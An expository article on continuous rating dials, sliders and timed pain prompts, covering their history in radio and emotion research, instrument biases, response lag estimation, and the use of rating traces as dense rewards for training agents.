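# Continuous rating dials and sliders: how real-time evaluations are recorded, distorted and used to train agents

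## Continuous rating and the fields that developed it

Continuous rating records what people feel or think about something while it is happening. A person, called the rater, turns a dial, moves a slider or repeatedly answers the same short question while watching a film, listening to a speech or undergoing a medical procedure. The series of values from one rater, ordered in time, is a rating trace. Psychologists use rating traces to study emotion and pain. Broadcasters and political consultants use them to measure audience reactions, and some computer scientists have used them to train learning programs.

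In *Culture Shapes Empathic Responses to Physical and Social Pain*, participants watched videos, some of them showing a person in pain, and used a dial to move a marker along an on-screen scale from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). The marker started at the midpoint for each video, and the computer recorded its position every half second. A three-minute video would produce a trace of 360 numbers, perhaps a run of 5s, then 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 as the scene got worse, then a slow climb. Fayn, Willemsen and colleagues (2021), in *Full throttle*, recorded the position of hand controls every 17 to 33 milliseconds while people watched film, or about 30 to 60 times a second. More readings do not always mean more information, because a long run of 3s may come from a rater whose feeling held steady or from one who forgot about the dial.

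### How three fields came to the method

Continuous rating was first developed in radio research. In September 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation began to fund a project on the social effects of radio, with $67,000 over three years. The Austrian social scientist Paul Lazarsfeld ran it and worked closely with Frank Stanton, a psychologist at the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS). For his doctorate, Stanton had built a toaster-sized box that sat in people's homes and recorded when the radio was on (Schmidt, 2006, *Radio Reception and Theories of Society*). He took its stylus and moving paper from the polygraph. He and Lazarsfeld then developed the Program Analyzer, which used a similar mechanism to record whether listeners liked what they were hearing.

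Hallonquist and Suchman (1944), in *Radio Research 1942–1943*, describe how it worked. Each listener held a green button in one hand and a red button in the other, pressing green for as long as they liked the broadcast, red for as long as they disliked it, and neither if they were indifferent. Each button drove a pen, which jumped an eighth of an inch sideways on a moving paper tape and stayed there until the listener let go. Two more pens marked the time. Ten people could take part in a session, and the researchers could play the recorded programme to as many groups as they wanted. They counted the likes and dislikes in six-second intervals and drew the totals as a curve.

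After the broadcast, an interviewer pinned the tape to the wall and asked the listeners to explain their presses. This was necessary because a red press had more than one meaning. Most listeners used red for "I would turn this off", but some also pressed it for a good villain in a melodrama they had no intention of turning off. Hallonquist and Suchman thought that interviews and careful instructions could deal with this ambiguity, which remains when a trace is read without an interview.

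Producers used the results to change programmes. One series opened with a proclamation in German, which scored −0.40 on a scale from −3.19 to +3.19. The producers replaced it with an opening in English, which scored +0.57 in the next broadcast tested. They then shortened that opening and put a musical theme in front of it, and this version scored +0.95. Hallonquist and Suchman offered this as evidence that the machine was valid. It is good evidence that producers could act on the score and raise it, but not that the series became better in any wider sense. A later classroom experiment gives some reason to distinguish the two claims. Researchers tried several labels for the two buttons, including "understand" and "don't understand", and "important" and "unimportant". Schmidt reports that only "I am getting what I want" and "I am not getting what I want" gave consistent results, and concludes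 that the device suited networks, which needed to know what people wanted at that moment, much better than it suited teachers.

CBS adopted the Analyzer at once, and the advertising firm McCann-Erickson paid a royalty for it from 1943. Later versions replaced the buttons with dials on 9-point or 100-point scales. Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, traces the method from these devices to the graphs that CNN ran beneath a presidential primary debate in June 2007, which showed a small panel's approval rising and falling as the candidates spoke. Media researchers now call the method continuous response measurement. A December 2024 review by Winkler and Appel, *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, lists studies that have used it for political speeches, health messages, stories and music. Mitchell also repeats a story from John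 Baggaley, who tested educational television in the 1980s. A producer saw that audience ratings were low whenever a certain presenter appeared and wanted to sack him immediately. Baggaley had to stop the producer and explain that a presenter with little visual appeal may still be a good teacher.

Emotion research adopted the dial through studies of married couples. Robert Levenson and John Gottman, in papers of 1983 and 1985, described a dial that turned through 180 degrees, from very negative to very positive, with neutral at the centre. In the procedure the Gottman Institute describes, a couple first talked in the laboratory, once about the events of the day and once about a problem in their marriage. Each spouse later returned alone, watched the videotape and kept adjusting the dial to show how they had felt during the conversation. A computer stored an average of the dial readings every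 ten seconds.

The spouses rated a replay of their argument, since rating while they argued would hardly have been possible. The trace follows the conversation moment by moment, but it records feelings that the videotape helped bring back, so it depends partly on memory. Researchers still use this design. In *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, couples spent ten minutes discussing each other's most annoying characteristics and ten discussing the most valuable ones, then watched the recordings on separate computers and rated their emotions second by second with a joystick. Film studies can do without the replay because viewers have a hand free to rate while they watch. For the film dataset *Emo-FilM*, participants loaded the films on their own computers and moved a cursor along a bar from 0 to 100, and the software kept one value per second.

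In pain research, Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman asked patients undergoing a colonoscopy to report their current discomfort once a minute, and afterwards to judge the whole procedure. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) then ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In one trial, 32 men held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt. Readings on a discomfort meter running from 0 to 14 were almost identical in the two trials at 60 seconds (8.44 and 8.34), and fell by an average of 2.65 points over the extra 30 seconds. The longer trial therefore included all the pain of the shorter one plus 30 seconds of milder pain. The men expected a third trial and could choose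 which of the two to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

### Why researchers wanted ratings made during the event

The radio researchers had faced a form of this problem fifty years earlier. Before the Program Analyzer, they relied on questionnaires after the broadcast, which rarely produced more than a general opinion of the programme. Listeners remembered only a few parts and gave more weight to the end than to the beginning. Stopping the programme at intervals to ask questions would have solved the memory problem but spoiled the listening, so as a compromise the researchers gave listeners a button to hold in their laps and press during the programme.

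Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, compared people's moment-to-moment feelings during film clips with their overall judgements afterwards. They picked twelve plotless clips, six pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier, waves on a beach) and six hard to watch (an amputation, victims of the Holocaust), and made a short version of each from roughly its first third. Each of 32 students saw half of the clips in the short version and half in the long one. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from moment to moment. After each clip they gave a retrospective evaluation, a single judgement of the whole episode, by marking on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or discomfort it had given them overall. Tripling the length of a clip changed this mark rather little, though it should have changed it a great deal if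 people had added up their feelings. The sum of two slider readings, the most extreme one and the average over the last ten seconds, correlated with the overall mark at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With those two readings held constant, the correlation between length and the overall mark was close to zero (0.06 and −0.02). The long clip of a puppy even scored slightly below the short one, although the average slider reading stayed positive until almost the end. Researchers call the small effect of length duration neglect, and the idea that people judge an episode by its peak and its end the peak-end rule. The study supports duration neglect better than the peak-end rule. For the unpleasant clips, the ending did not help predict the overall mark once the peak was known. The plain average of the slider readings also added no information beyond the peak and the end,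 so clips that produce such even ratings can hardly separate a peak-end rule from simple averaging.

The colonoscopy patients gave stronger evidence about duration because their procedures varied so much in length, from 4 to 69 minutes. Duration had no significant effect on any of their later judgements, including those they gave a month afterwards, while the worst and final moments predicted those judgements well. The cold-water result is consistent with this. The worst moment was about equally bad in both trials and the last moment was milder in the longer one, so the men remembered the longer trial as easier. Most of them knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use that fact when they chose between the two.

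Retrospective evaluations still have value, and in ordinary cases they broadly agree with the trace. Radio listeners who called a programme "very interesting" on the questionnaire had averaged +1.28 on the Program Analyzer, and those who called themselves bored had averaged −0.07. But a single judgement cannot show which parts of the programme interested them. As Winkler and Appel point out, the same overall score can come from a feeling that rose throughout or one that fell throughout.

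### Why a trace looks like a ready-made reward

This is also what makes a trace attractive to people who train machines. In machine learning, an agent is a program that acts in steps: at each step it receives a description of its situation and selects an action. The rule by which it selects is its policy. A reward is a number that the agent receives for a step, and training consists of adjusting the policy so that the rewards add up to more. For an episode of T steps, the quantity to increase is the return,

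G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. Many systems also shrink the later terms a little, so that early rewards count for more.

A robot arm that clears a table in three minutes, making ten small movements a second, takes 1,800 actions. If a person gives a single score at the end, the reward is sparse. The other 1,799 actions receive a reward of zero, and the learning algorithm has to determine which movements earned the score. This is called credit assignment, and with sparse rewards it can take a very large number of episodes. A dense reward gives a value for every step, but somebody has to supply those values, and it is hard to write a formula that measures progress on a half-cleared table.

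A person with a dial seems to solve this. They watch the arm, turning the dial up when the arm lifts a glass safely and down when it drags the tablecloth. A computer that reads the dial ten times a second records 1,800 numbers, one for each action, in the same format as a dense reward, and nobody has to write a formula.

In their film study, Fredrickson and Kahneman contrast the way people judge episodes with a model they call temporal integration, which values an episode by the area under the curve of momentary feeling. An agent's return is the same area, computed in steps. An agent that learns from the trace of a patient's discomfort is therefore penalized for each additional minute of pain. If it learned only from the patient's verdict afterwards, it could improve its score by adding a few milder minutes at the end, as the cold-water trial did. The trace is clearly the better training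 signal in this respect, provided that the zero of the scale is in the right place. If the computer passes on the readings of a 1-to-9 dial unchanged, even "very negative" counts as a gain of one point, and the agent gains by prolonging a bad episode. Subtracting 5, so that neutral becomes zero, removes that incentive.

Whether the numbers are suitable for this use depends partly on what the rater was judging. A student who moves a slider while watching a film reports their own feeling, which nobody else can observe directly, so there is no second record to check the trace against. When people judge someone else, that person's own report can provide one. In *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions*, the members of 121 couples watched a video of their own seven-minute conversation and rated, for every 30 seconds, both what they had felt and what they thought their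 partner had felt. One partner's report can then serve as a standard for the other's guess, though the report has errors of its own. Memory can distort observers' judgements too. In the colonoscopy study, the doctors and nurses gave overall judgements of each patient's discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings, and they also went by the worst and the last moments.

Rating an agent's performance is a different task, because the rating should reflect what the agent did, not how the rater feels. Someone who is still annoyed about a broken glass may leave the dial low while the arm stacks the next four plates correctly. The trace then accurately records the rater's annoyance, but using it as a reward punishes four good actions. The red presses for the melodrama villain also mixed feelings with judgments of performance, as did the producer's reading of his presenter's ratings. Most of what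 researchers know about the accuracy of dials comes from people rating their own feelings or somebody else's, so it only partly applies to rating agents.

Even a rater who evaluates the right object produces an imperfect record. The hand moves after the rater has made a judgement. A reading can depend on the path the rater took to reach it (hysteresis) and on the dial's previous position (anchoring). Rating may change the experience (reactivity), and two raters of the same scene seldom produce the same curve. Let e(t) be the evaluation a rater holds at moment t, and d(t) the number the computer stores for that moment. Training an agent directly on a trace treats d(t) as if it were e(t).

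## Dials, sliders and timed questions

The computer receives the position of a control or the answer to a question, not the rater's evaluation e(t) itself. Controls differ in what it means when the rater's hand is still. A dial stays where the rater leaves it, even if the rater has forgotten about it. So do on-screen sliders and throttles, which are levers made for flight simulators that slide between two stops.

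Most joysticks contain a spring that pushes the stick back to the centre. *A Survey on Physiological Signal-Based Emotion Recognition* counts this as an advantage over a mouse, presumably because a rater can return to neutral by letting go. But holding a strong rating takes constant pressure, and if the hand relaxes during an absorbing scene, the computer records a neutral rating.

Researchers also connect the stick in two different ways. In *Decreased intersubject synchrony in dynamic valence ratings of sad movie contents*, the position of the stick was the rating. Participants pushed it forward for a positive scene and pulled it back for a negative one, and the computer stored the position four times a second on a scale from −1000 to 1000. Half of them used the opposite directions, so that a general tendency to push rather than pull would cancel out. In *Effects of voice on emotional arousal*,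 the stick steered a cursor around a square grid, with one axis for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and one for arousal (how activated or calm it is). Letting go stopped the cursor but left it where it was. If j(t) is the stick's distance from the centre along one axis and c(t) is the cursor's position, then roughly

dc/dt = k · j(t),

where k sets the speed. Here a centred stick means "no change", and anyone who took j(t) for the rating would be studying how fast the rating moved. The computer in that study saved both.

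A round touchpad can't directly record the maximum on two dimensions at once. When a rater slides a thumb diagonally to the edge to report a feeling that is as pleasant and as activated as possible, each coordinate reaches only 0.71 of its maximum, or 7.8 on a scale from 1 to 9. The software for *AVDOS-VR*, a set of virtual-reality videos with ratings, stretches the circle into a square so that this thumb position counts as 9 on both dimensions. It also stores a new rating only when the value changes by a full step of the scale, so an analyst has to fill the gaps with the last stored value.

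Woodworth and Borst, in *Study of Interfaces for Time-Continuous Emotion Reporting* (2024), describe a program called CARMA, in which raters move a slider beside a video with a mouse or the arrow keys. The keys move the slider in steps and feel the same at every level, so the rater has to look at the screen to know the current rating. Geha, Schulman and colleagues (2018), in *Brain activity associated with pain in inherited erythromelalgia*, used a sensor that measures the gap between thumb and index finger, from touching (no pain) to the widest possible span (the worst pain imaginable). In *No Relationships Between the Within-Subjects' Variability of Pain Intensity Reports*, people instead said a number from 0 to 100 after each of 49 bursts of heat on the arm. Spoken ratings avoid errors from the hand slipping, but they provide no values for the time between questions.

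| Instrument and example | What the computer or researcher stores | How often | When the hand relaxes | Does the rater see the current value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary dial (the study of culture and empathy) | Marker position, 1 to 9 | 2 times a second | Stays put | Yes, as a marker |
| On-screen slider (Emo-FilM) | Cursor position, 0 to 100 | Once a second | Stays put | Yes, as a cursor |
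| Joystick that steers a cursor (*Effects of voice on emotional arousal*) | Stick and cursor positions | 10 times a second | Stick centres, cursor stays | Yes, as a cursor |
| Two throttles (Fayn and colleagues) | Lever positions, 0 to 100 | 30 to 60 times a second | Stay put | Yes, on two sliders |
| Finger-span sensor (Geha and colleagues) | Gap between thumb and finger | 20 times a second | No spring; the fingers must hold the gap | Yes, as a coloured bar |
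| Arrow keys (CARMA) | Slider position | As the software sets it | Stays put | Yes, on the slider |
| Spoken number (the heat test) | A number, 0 to 100 | Once per stimulus | Nothing to hold | No |

### Two ratings at once

Emotion researchers often want two ratings at once, such as valence and arousal. A rater can give both by using a mouse to choose a point in a square grid, but hands seldom move exactly horizontally or vertically, so changing one rating tends to shift the other too.

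Fayn and colleagues measured how much changing one rating disturbs another when a single hand controls both. Sixty people watched two numbers on a screen, labelled "interest" and "confusion", which changed every four seconds. They had to match both numbers, once with a mouse on a grid and once with a throttle in each hand. Just after a change, the mouse was on average 12 points further from the targets than the throttles on the 100-point scale, and the throttles then closed the remaining gap faster, by an extra 2.9 points a second. For the first 44 seconds, only one number changed at a time, so the other rating should not have moved. Its median standard deviation was zero with the throttles but 4.68 with the mouse, and no participant held it still with the mouse. A correlation between two mouse ratings would therefore come partly from the movement of the wrist. Nearly all participants (93.5%)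 preferred the throttles.

Unlike the mouse, the throttles required both hands, had stops that the rater could feel, and moved two separate sliders at the edges of the screen. Because these features all changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them helped, or that two hands are always better.

The same people then watched a scene of just under three minutes from *The Pursuit of Happyness*, in which the picture turned upside down for 25 seconds to confuse them. They were split into three groups of 20. One group rated confusion with a single throttle, and the other two rated both confusion and interest, one with two throttles and one with a mouse. Confusion rose in all three groups when the picture flipped. Ratings in the mouse group were about 11 points higher overall than in the one-throttle group, though with groups this small the true gap could be anywhere from 1 to 21 points.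 The two throttle groups hardly differed. The device didn't change the shape of the response but probably shifted its level, which matters if a researcher pools traces from different devices or treats a fixed number as neutral. Rating a second feeling did not visibly distort the confusion ratings, since the average confusion traces of people with one throttle and with two did not differ significantly at any moment during a 13-minute film.

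What the rater sees can matter as well as what the hand holds. Woodworth and Borst asked 26 students in virtual-reality headsets to report the valence and arousal of words such as "angry", "relaxed" and "curious" by placing their thumbs on trackpads, which the computer read 50 times a second. The students saw their ratings in one of four forms:

- a circle with four possible colours, one for each combination of high or low valence and arousal
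- a circle that blended those colours
- a cartoon face that changed with both ratings
- a pair of faces, one for each rating

The four-colour circle was fastest, at 3.4 seconds a word, compared with 4.3 for either kind of face and 4.7 for the blended circle. The word affected the time more than the display did, with "happy" taking 3.1 seconds and "curious" 5.0. These times include reading the word and deciding what it means. Students ranked the blended circle far above the four-colour one and praised its precision, but their repeated ratings of the same word varied about as much with either circle.

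The displays also changed the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated the arousal of "relaxed" at 2.7 with the blended circle and 4.5 with the single face. They rated "angry" at 7.5 with the circle and 6.0 with the face, so subtracting a constant would not make the ratings from the two displays match. Woodworth and Borst infer that the interface affected how people perceived the emotion.

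That inference is uncertain because the displays used different controls. Raters used one thumb for both ratings with the circles, but a separate thumb for each rating with the faces. Moving one thumb diagonally across a pad may itself produce more extreme arousal ratings.

### Training the hand

A rating can be inaccurate because the person judged poorly or because they moved the device poorly, and the trace alone doesn't show which. Geha and colleagues tested for the second problem by having their two patients, a mother and son with an inherited disorder that causes burning pain, practise with the finger-span sensor before they rated any pain. A bar on the screen grew and shrank for a minute while they tried to match its length with their fingers. They could see the correct length, so any error came from the eye and hand. To pass, they needed a correlation above 0.75 between finger span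 and bar length, and both managed it within two attempts.

The researchers used the same idea in the brain scanner. After rating their pain, the patients rated a moving bar that replayed their pain ratings. The hand movements were therefore similar in both tasks, and the researchers subtracted the brain activity during the bar task from the activity during the pain task.

A correlation of 0.75 is a fairly lenient test. It takes no account of level or range, so a rater who always reads 20 points too high, or who moves half as far as the bar, can still score a perfect 1. It also forgives delay. If the bar rises and falls smoothly once every P seconds, and a rater copies it perfectly but L seconds late, the correlation is

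r = cos(2πL/P).

The correlation stays above 0.75 as long as the delay L is less than about 0.115 times the cycle length P. With a 20-second cycle, a rater who was 2.3 seconds late throughout would pass. Reporting the delay and the average error in scale points alongside the correlation would show these faults.

Other researchers calibrate the control to each participant's hand. In *Beauty at a glance*, participants rated pleasure by spreading two fingertips on a tablet, which measured the distance between them once a second. The software first recorded each person's narrowest and widest comfortable spread and used these as the ends of the scale, so that people with small hands could still report great pleasure.

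Practice with a rating bar does not teach people what a 6 should feel like. *Effects of Pain-Reporting Education Program on Children's Pain Reports* describes a randomized trial that addressed this problem by teaching children, before an operation, how to report pain. Afterwards, the trained children's ratings on four pain scales correlated with one another at 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.73 to 0.90 for untrained children. The training made ratings more consistent across the scales, but not necessarily more accurate, since children who exaggerated equally on all four would also produce high correlations.

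### What the marks on a scale do

Designers often add tick marks to a slider to help people use it. In *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders* (2016), Matejka, Glueck and colleagues tested how such marks affect responses, using about 2,000 online workers and 250,000 trials. In the main task, each person saw 50 shades of grey, spaced evenly from white to black, and clicked on a line to show how black each one was. The clicks should therefore have been spread evenly. With five ticks on the line, the middle one received more than 5.5 times its share of clicks, although the slider did not snap to the ticks. Making the ticks fainter hardly helped. Labels without ticks attracted fewer clicks. A line of alternating dark and light bands caused hardly more clustering than a plain line, with a small spike in the middle.

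A second task asked people to find an exact percentage, such as 32. Sliders that displayed the current number gave the smallest errors but were among the slowest to use, and in the grey task they drew people towards round numbers such as 10, 50 and 75. Some people miscounted unlabelled ticks and landed almost exactly ten points from the target. Matejka and colleagues recommend avoiding ticks, and suggest the banded line with labels only at its ends when low bias is the priority.

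These people made single clicks on still images. In a rating trace, the same attraction would probably appear as plateaus. For example, a rater might stay at 50 for a while as their feeling drifts from 45 to 55. The sliders in the throttle experiment had marks at 25, 50 and 75, so flat stretches at those values are somewhat suspect. To keep numbers out of the rater's sight, the physical pain slider in *Eliciting the rubber hand illusion* has only words at its two ends, and the experimenter reads the value on another screen.

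People can set an on-screen slider accurately when they know the number they want. Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied Norwegian adults who had answered short surveys on their phones four times a day for 30 days. At the end, the researchers asked them to enter 31 on a slider from 0 to 100, in one attempt. The average answer was 31.01, with a standard deviation of 3.28; 59% entered exactly 31, and 87% were between 30 and 32. Age made very little difference. These results suggest that entering a value by touch on a phone adds little error, but the participants had time to aim, and those who had dropped out during the month never took the test.

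Participants agreed less about what the scale meant. On a line from −50 ("very bad") to 50 ("very good"), 89% put neutral within five points of zero. On a line from 0 to 100 for happiness, 82% put it within five points of 50. Among the others, a person's neutral point correlated strongly with their average rating over the month (above 0.7 on both lines), which suggests that some of them took "neutral" to mean "how I usually feel". An agent's reward depends on where the rater puts neutral. If a rater's neutral is 60 and the program subtracts 50, the agent receives a reward of 10 for every step the rater feels neutral about.

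Cloos and colleagues also checked whether people's use of the scale drifted. Before and after the month, participants rated how happy or sad they and others would feel in imagined situations. The rating line had no starting marker, since a marker at the midpoint can affect ratings. The median change was zero for 12 of the 16 ratings and between 2 and 5 points for the rest, but individuals' ratings were less steady. For their own sadness at losing a wallet, the middle half of the changes ranged from −7 to +17. A group average can therefore be stable while one person gives the same rating to different feelings a month apart, which is a problem for an agent that learns from a single rater.

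### One rating a minute

Doctors cannot always expect a patient to attend steadily to a dial. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, followed 154 patients through a colonoscopy and 133 through lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up stones in the body. Patients rated their pain once a minute by pointing to a place on a scale, as Shadmehr (2013) describes.

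*Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, describes a later trial with 682 patients that used a computer to record pain ratings. The patient held a device that moved a marker up and down a picture of a thermometer-like scale, from "no pain" to "extreme pain", or told an assistant where to put the marker. The computer prompted the patient for a rating 30 seconds after the examination began and every 60 seconds after that until it ended, and converted each marker position into a score from 0 to 10. An examination of 27 minutes, about the average, yields 27 prompted ratings.

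A great deal can happen between two of them. *Patient pain during colonoscopy* (2002) treats the pain as a series of episodes and lists loops in the instrument among its causes. Suppose a spike of pain lasts 10 seconds and begins at a random moment. If patients rate only the instant of the prompt, the chance that a prompt falls within the spike is

10 / 60 = 1/6.

If a patient's pain stays at 3 for 27 minutes, apart from one such spike to 9, the highest recorded rating is 3 five times out of six. Over many such patients, the recorded peak averages 4, even though every patient reached 9. The chance of catching at least one spike rises with the number of spikes. With five at independent times, it is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%, and it takes 17 to pass 95%.

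Missed spikes can only make a recorded peak too low. Careless ratings can make it too high, because the highest of 27 slightly random numbers will usually be one that erred upwards. In the 2003 trial the recorded peaks averaged about 8 out of 10, so missed spikes can have lowered the average by at most about 2 points. The computer also tracked the marker between prompts, so it would have recorded a spike if the patient moved the marker without being asked. In the 1996 study, missed peaks are unlikely to explain the link between the worst moment and memory, since random gaps in a measurement normally weaken a correlation. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) reports a correlation of 0.67 between memory and the average of the peak and end ratings in the colonoscopy group.

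Slow sampling works much better for averages. In the example, the spike raises the patient's true average by 6 × 10/1,620, or 0.037 points. A rating falls within the spike one time in six, and then the recorded average rises by 6/27, or 0.22 points. One sixth of 0.22 is again 0.037, so the recorded average is correct over many patients, even though it is wrong for each one. Redelmeier and colleagues could rely on this when they left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes in half of their patients, to make the ending milder. They measured final pain as the average over the last three minutes, which contain only about three prompts. Across 682 people, this average was still clearly lower in the group with the extra minutes, at 1.7 against 2.5.

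Prompts also solve the problem of people forgetting to move the dial, because someone who gives three 3s in a row has answered three times. This matters with medical patients. In the 2003 trial, about nine in ten had received a sedative or painkiller. When a patient cannot answer, an observer can estimate the discomfort instead. An observer did this every 60 seconds for 53 colonoscopy patients, and the peak and end of those estimates predicted the patients' own later judgements about as well (0.71).

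One rating a minute is very little for training an agent. The robot arm that clears a table in three minutes would get only three ratings for its 1,800 actions. A dial, or a mouse hovering over a scale as in some agent-training interfaces, supplies a rating for every action, but it also makes the rater's reaction time matter far more. A three-second delay is a twentieth of the interval between one-minute prompts, but at ten actions a second it shifts the rating by thirty actions.

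## The delay between an event and its rating

When someone in a video bursts out laughing, a rater's dial does not move at once. The rater has to notice the laugh, judge how much it changes the mood, decide to change the rating, and turn the dial. The time from the event to the movement of the dial is the response lag, L, which is the sum of the times these steps take:

L = L(perceive) + L(judge) + L(decide) + L(move).

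A rater takes time to notice and judge an event, such as a laugh, so their evaluation e(t) lags behind the event. They then take time to decide how to move the dial and to move it, so the stored number d(t) lags behind the evaluation. A better dial mainly shortens the time spent moving it.

A rating trace shows only the total delay, but researchers can learn something about its parts by comparing tasks that share some steps. Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance*, asked 48 raters to hold down a key whenever a particular person in a short clip was laughing and, in a separate task, whenever a circle was visible. The share of raters pressing the key rose more steeply when a circle appeared than when a laugh began, so their timing varied less for the circle. The key press was the same in both tasks, so the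 extra variation for laughter came from perceiving and judging it. Raters probably had different ideas of when a laugh begins. They agreed even less about when one ends, since laughter often fades into speech.

### Five events timed by hand

Mariooryad and Busso (2013), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, measured the lag in recordings from SEMAINE, a database of conversations between a person and an operator who plays a happy, gloomy, angry or pragmatic character. Raters watched the person on video and moved a mouse cursor along a line, rating one dimension at a time. Mariooryad and Busso picked five moments when the person's expression clearly changed, and used the traces of six raters to find when each rater responded. The average lag was 3.18 seconds for arousal (which they call activation) and 3.45 seconds for valence. Most lags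 were between one and six seconds.

Individual lags varied a great deal. For one event, the six raters changed their valence ratings between 1.4 and 9.9 seconds later. Someone has to decide which cursor movement was a response to which event, and a movement ten seconds after an event may well be a response to something else. In five of the 60 cases the rater did not respond at all, and correcting for delay cannot recover a missing response.

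The lag depended on the event at least as much as on the rater. For a single event, the standard deviation between raters averaged 1.30 seconds for arousal and 1.58 for valence. For a single rater, the standard deviation between events averaged 1.73 and 1.93 seconds. So subtracting each rater's exact average lag would still typically leave individual responses almost two seconds off. These figures come from only five events, all of them clear, and subtle changes of expression may well produce more variable lags.

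Delays of this size matter because people speak in short turns. The median speaking turn in SEMAINE lasts 2.76 seconds, which is less than the average lag. If a rater responds 3.45 seconds late to a turn of that length, the response to the first word appears 0.69 seconds after the turn has ended, during a pause, the operator's reply or the person's next turn. Researchers often average the ratings over a turn to get one label for it, and here the label would consist entirely of responses to earlier behaviour. Longer turns are affected less. If a turn lasts D seconds and D is greater than the lag L, a share L/D of its label comes from earlier behaviour, or about 35% for a ten-second turn with a 3.45-second lag. Mariooryad and Busso suspect that this is one reason programs had been poor at recognizing emotion in these recordings.

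### Estimating the lag from a whole recording

Timing events by hand is slow, and many recordings have few events clear enough to time. Cross-correlation uses the whole recording instead. Let x(t) be a measurement of what the rater is watching, such as how far the corners of a person's mouth are raised. A computer calculates the correlation between x(t) and the rating τ seconds later, d(t + τ), and repeats this for many values of τ. The value of τ that gives the strongest correlation is the estimated lag.

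Mariooryad and Busso replace the correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They choose the shift

τ̂ = arg max I(X; Y_τ),

where X is a set of facial features and Y_τ is the rating τ seconds later. X contains 23 numbers for each video frame: software scores for 20 facial movements, such as raising the inner eyebrow, and three angles of the head. If the features and the ratings follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

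I(X; Y) = ½ log [ det(Σ_XX) · det(Σ_YY) / det(Σ) ].

Here Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the facial features, Σ_YY is that of the rating, and Σ is that of the features and rating together. The determinant of a covariance matrix, det, measures how widely the values are spread. If the face and the rating are unrelated, det(Σ) equals the product of det(Σ_XX) and det(Σ_YY), and I is zero. A closer relation makes det(Σ) smaller and I larger.

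For a single rating, the formula simplifies to

I = −½ log(1 − R²),

where R is the correlation between the ratings and the best linear prediction of them from the face. The method therefore finds the shift at which the face best predicts the rating. With only one facial feature, it would choose the same shift as cross-correlation. With 23, it saves the researcher from having to decide in advance which movements matter and whether each one should raise or lower the rating.

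Mariooryad and Busso tried every shift from 0 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.04 seconds. The mutual information rose, levelled off and then fell. They took the first peak, even where a later one was slightly higher, in order to favour short lags. For the average of all the raters' traces, this gave a lag of 4.57 seconds for arousal and 4.25 for valence. They also estimated a lag for each of the eight raters, six of whom they had timed by hand:

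| Rater | Arousal, timed by hand (s) | Arousal, estimated (s) | Valence, timed by hand (s) | Valence, estimated (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | 2.00 | 2.56 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.68 | 3.84 |
| 3 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.94 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 7.52 | 5.31 | 10.88 |
| 5 | 3.64 | 5.52 | 4.39 | 3.44 |
| 6 | 3.84 | 6.08 | 3.20 | 6.00 |
| 7 | – | 3.04 | – | 1.92 |
| 8 | – | 3.92 | – | 1.44 |

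The two methods largely agree on which raters were slow, but much less on how slow they were. For rater 4, the estimated delay of almost 11 seconds is twice the figure from the hand timings.

The estimates are imprecise because the curve of mutual information is nearly flat. For arousal, the average curve stays between about 0.145 and 0.160 bits over the whole range of shifts. By the simplified formula, that corresponds to an R between 0.43 and 0.45, so the face predicts the rating almost equally well at the best shift and the worst. Flat curves are expected when ratings change slowly, because a small delay then hardly lowers the correlation.

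With a curve this flat, small changes in method can change the estimated lag considerably. Mariooryad and Busso, in *Analysis and Compensation of the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, had earlier analysed the same recordings by sorting the ratings into categories instead of assuming a Gaussian distribution. They estimated the lag for arousal at 2.27 seconds with two categories, 2.84 with three and 3.94 with four. The method also returns a lag when the face carries little information about the ratings, as with power (how strong or weak the person seemed), for which the Gaussian version gave about ten seconds. Mariooryad and Busso left power out of their later tests.

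### When the feeling itself is slow

The estimated lags may also be longer than the hand timings because an estimate depends on the whole movement of the rating, while a hand timing ends when the rater responds. If the rating takes several seconds to climb to its new level, the estimated lag includes part of that climb.

Suppose a rater starts to respond L seconds after a change, and the rating then approaches its new level with time constant T, the time it needs to cover about 63% of the distance. If the thing they are rating rises and falls smoothly once every P seconds, the best-fitting shift is

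τ̂ = L + (P / 2π) · arctan(2πT / P).

With L = 1, T = 2 and P = 20 seconds, the estimated lag is 2.8 seconds, although the rater starts to respond after 1 second. For slower changes, the estimate approaches L + T. The rating may climb gradually because the rater moves the dial cautiously or because the feeling itself builds slowly, and the correlation is the same in both cases. Smoothing also makes the rise and fall of the trace about 15% smaller in this example, and shifting the trace in time does not correct this. The formula assumes that ratings rise and fall at the same speed, but often they do not.

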